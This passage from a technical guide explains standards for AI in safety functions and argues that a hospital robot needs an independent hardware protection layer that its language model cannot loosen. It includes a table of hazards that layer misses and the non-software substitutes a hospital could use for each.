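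Standards for AI in safety functions are less settled. A technical report, TR 5469 (ISO/IEC, 2024), describes methods for using AI inside a safety function and for using a conventional safety function to protect equipment that AI controls. A technical specification, TS 22440, is meant to add requirements, and DIN, the German standards body, lists both uses in the planned scope of the specification's first part. The third part, which contains examples, was still a committee draft when the ISO/IEC comment period closed on 11 April 2026. A supplier can use such a draft as guidance but cannot yet certify against it.

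### What needs an independent layer

The conventional arrangement suits the hospital robot. Feng and colleagues argue in their survey that checks on text can't confirm that an action respects physical limits, and recommend safeguards in hardware that block unsafe commands during execution. Five functions should work without the language model, the vision-language model or the speech software:

- stopping for a person or obstacle in the robot's path
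- keeping the speed below a fixed maximum
- responding to the physical stop button
- staying stopped until an authorised person restarts the robot
- stopping if the main computer or its connection fails

This layer is independent only if it has its own sensors and processor and does not take its limits from the software it guards. If the language model can shorten the scanner's stopping distance after inferring that the aisle is clear, one wrong inference defeats both layers. The model can be allowed to tighten the limits, at the risk of needless stops, but never to loosen them.

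The layer reacts to distance, speed and contact. Many of the rules in this hospital concern things that none of those measurements reveal.

| Hazard | Why the protective layer misses it | What the hospital could do instead |
|---|---|---|
| Wet floor | Water has no height for a scanner to detect | Put a solid barrier across the wet area |
| Drip line across the aisle | It is too thin, or hangs above the scanner's beam | Keep lines out of the aisle, or have staff check it |
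| Zone around the wrong bed | The robot keeps a normal distance from both beds | Set one minimum distance for every bed |
| Patient with an infection | Nothing about the bed's shape changes | Close the room to the robot with a badge |
| Rule erased by a restart | An empty list of rules looks the same as a quiet day | Keep the robot parked until staff confirm the list |

Each substitute in the last column works even if the robot misunderstands every word. Using one alongside the language-derived constraint can support a stronger safety claim than either could alone. Suppose the chain from sentence to constraint fails for 17% of rules about wet floors, and cleaners forget the barrier 1% of the time. If the two failures are independent, both occur in 0.17% of cases. If they tend to coincide, for instance because a rushed cleaner both mumbles and forgets, that figure can rise to at most 1%. Checking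 299 barriers is also easier than staging 299 conversations with a robot.

Some rules have no substitute of this kind. If the nurse wants the robot to stay a metre away from one patient who is frightened of it, only the software can tell that patient's bed from the other. A reviewer could accept the robot here, because a mistake would cause distress and the nurse could step in. If a mistake could pull out a drip line and the hospital can't keep the lines clear, the reviewer should refuse to approve the robot for the aisle until the supplier has trial results that support using it there.
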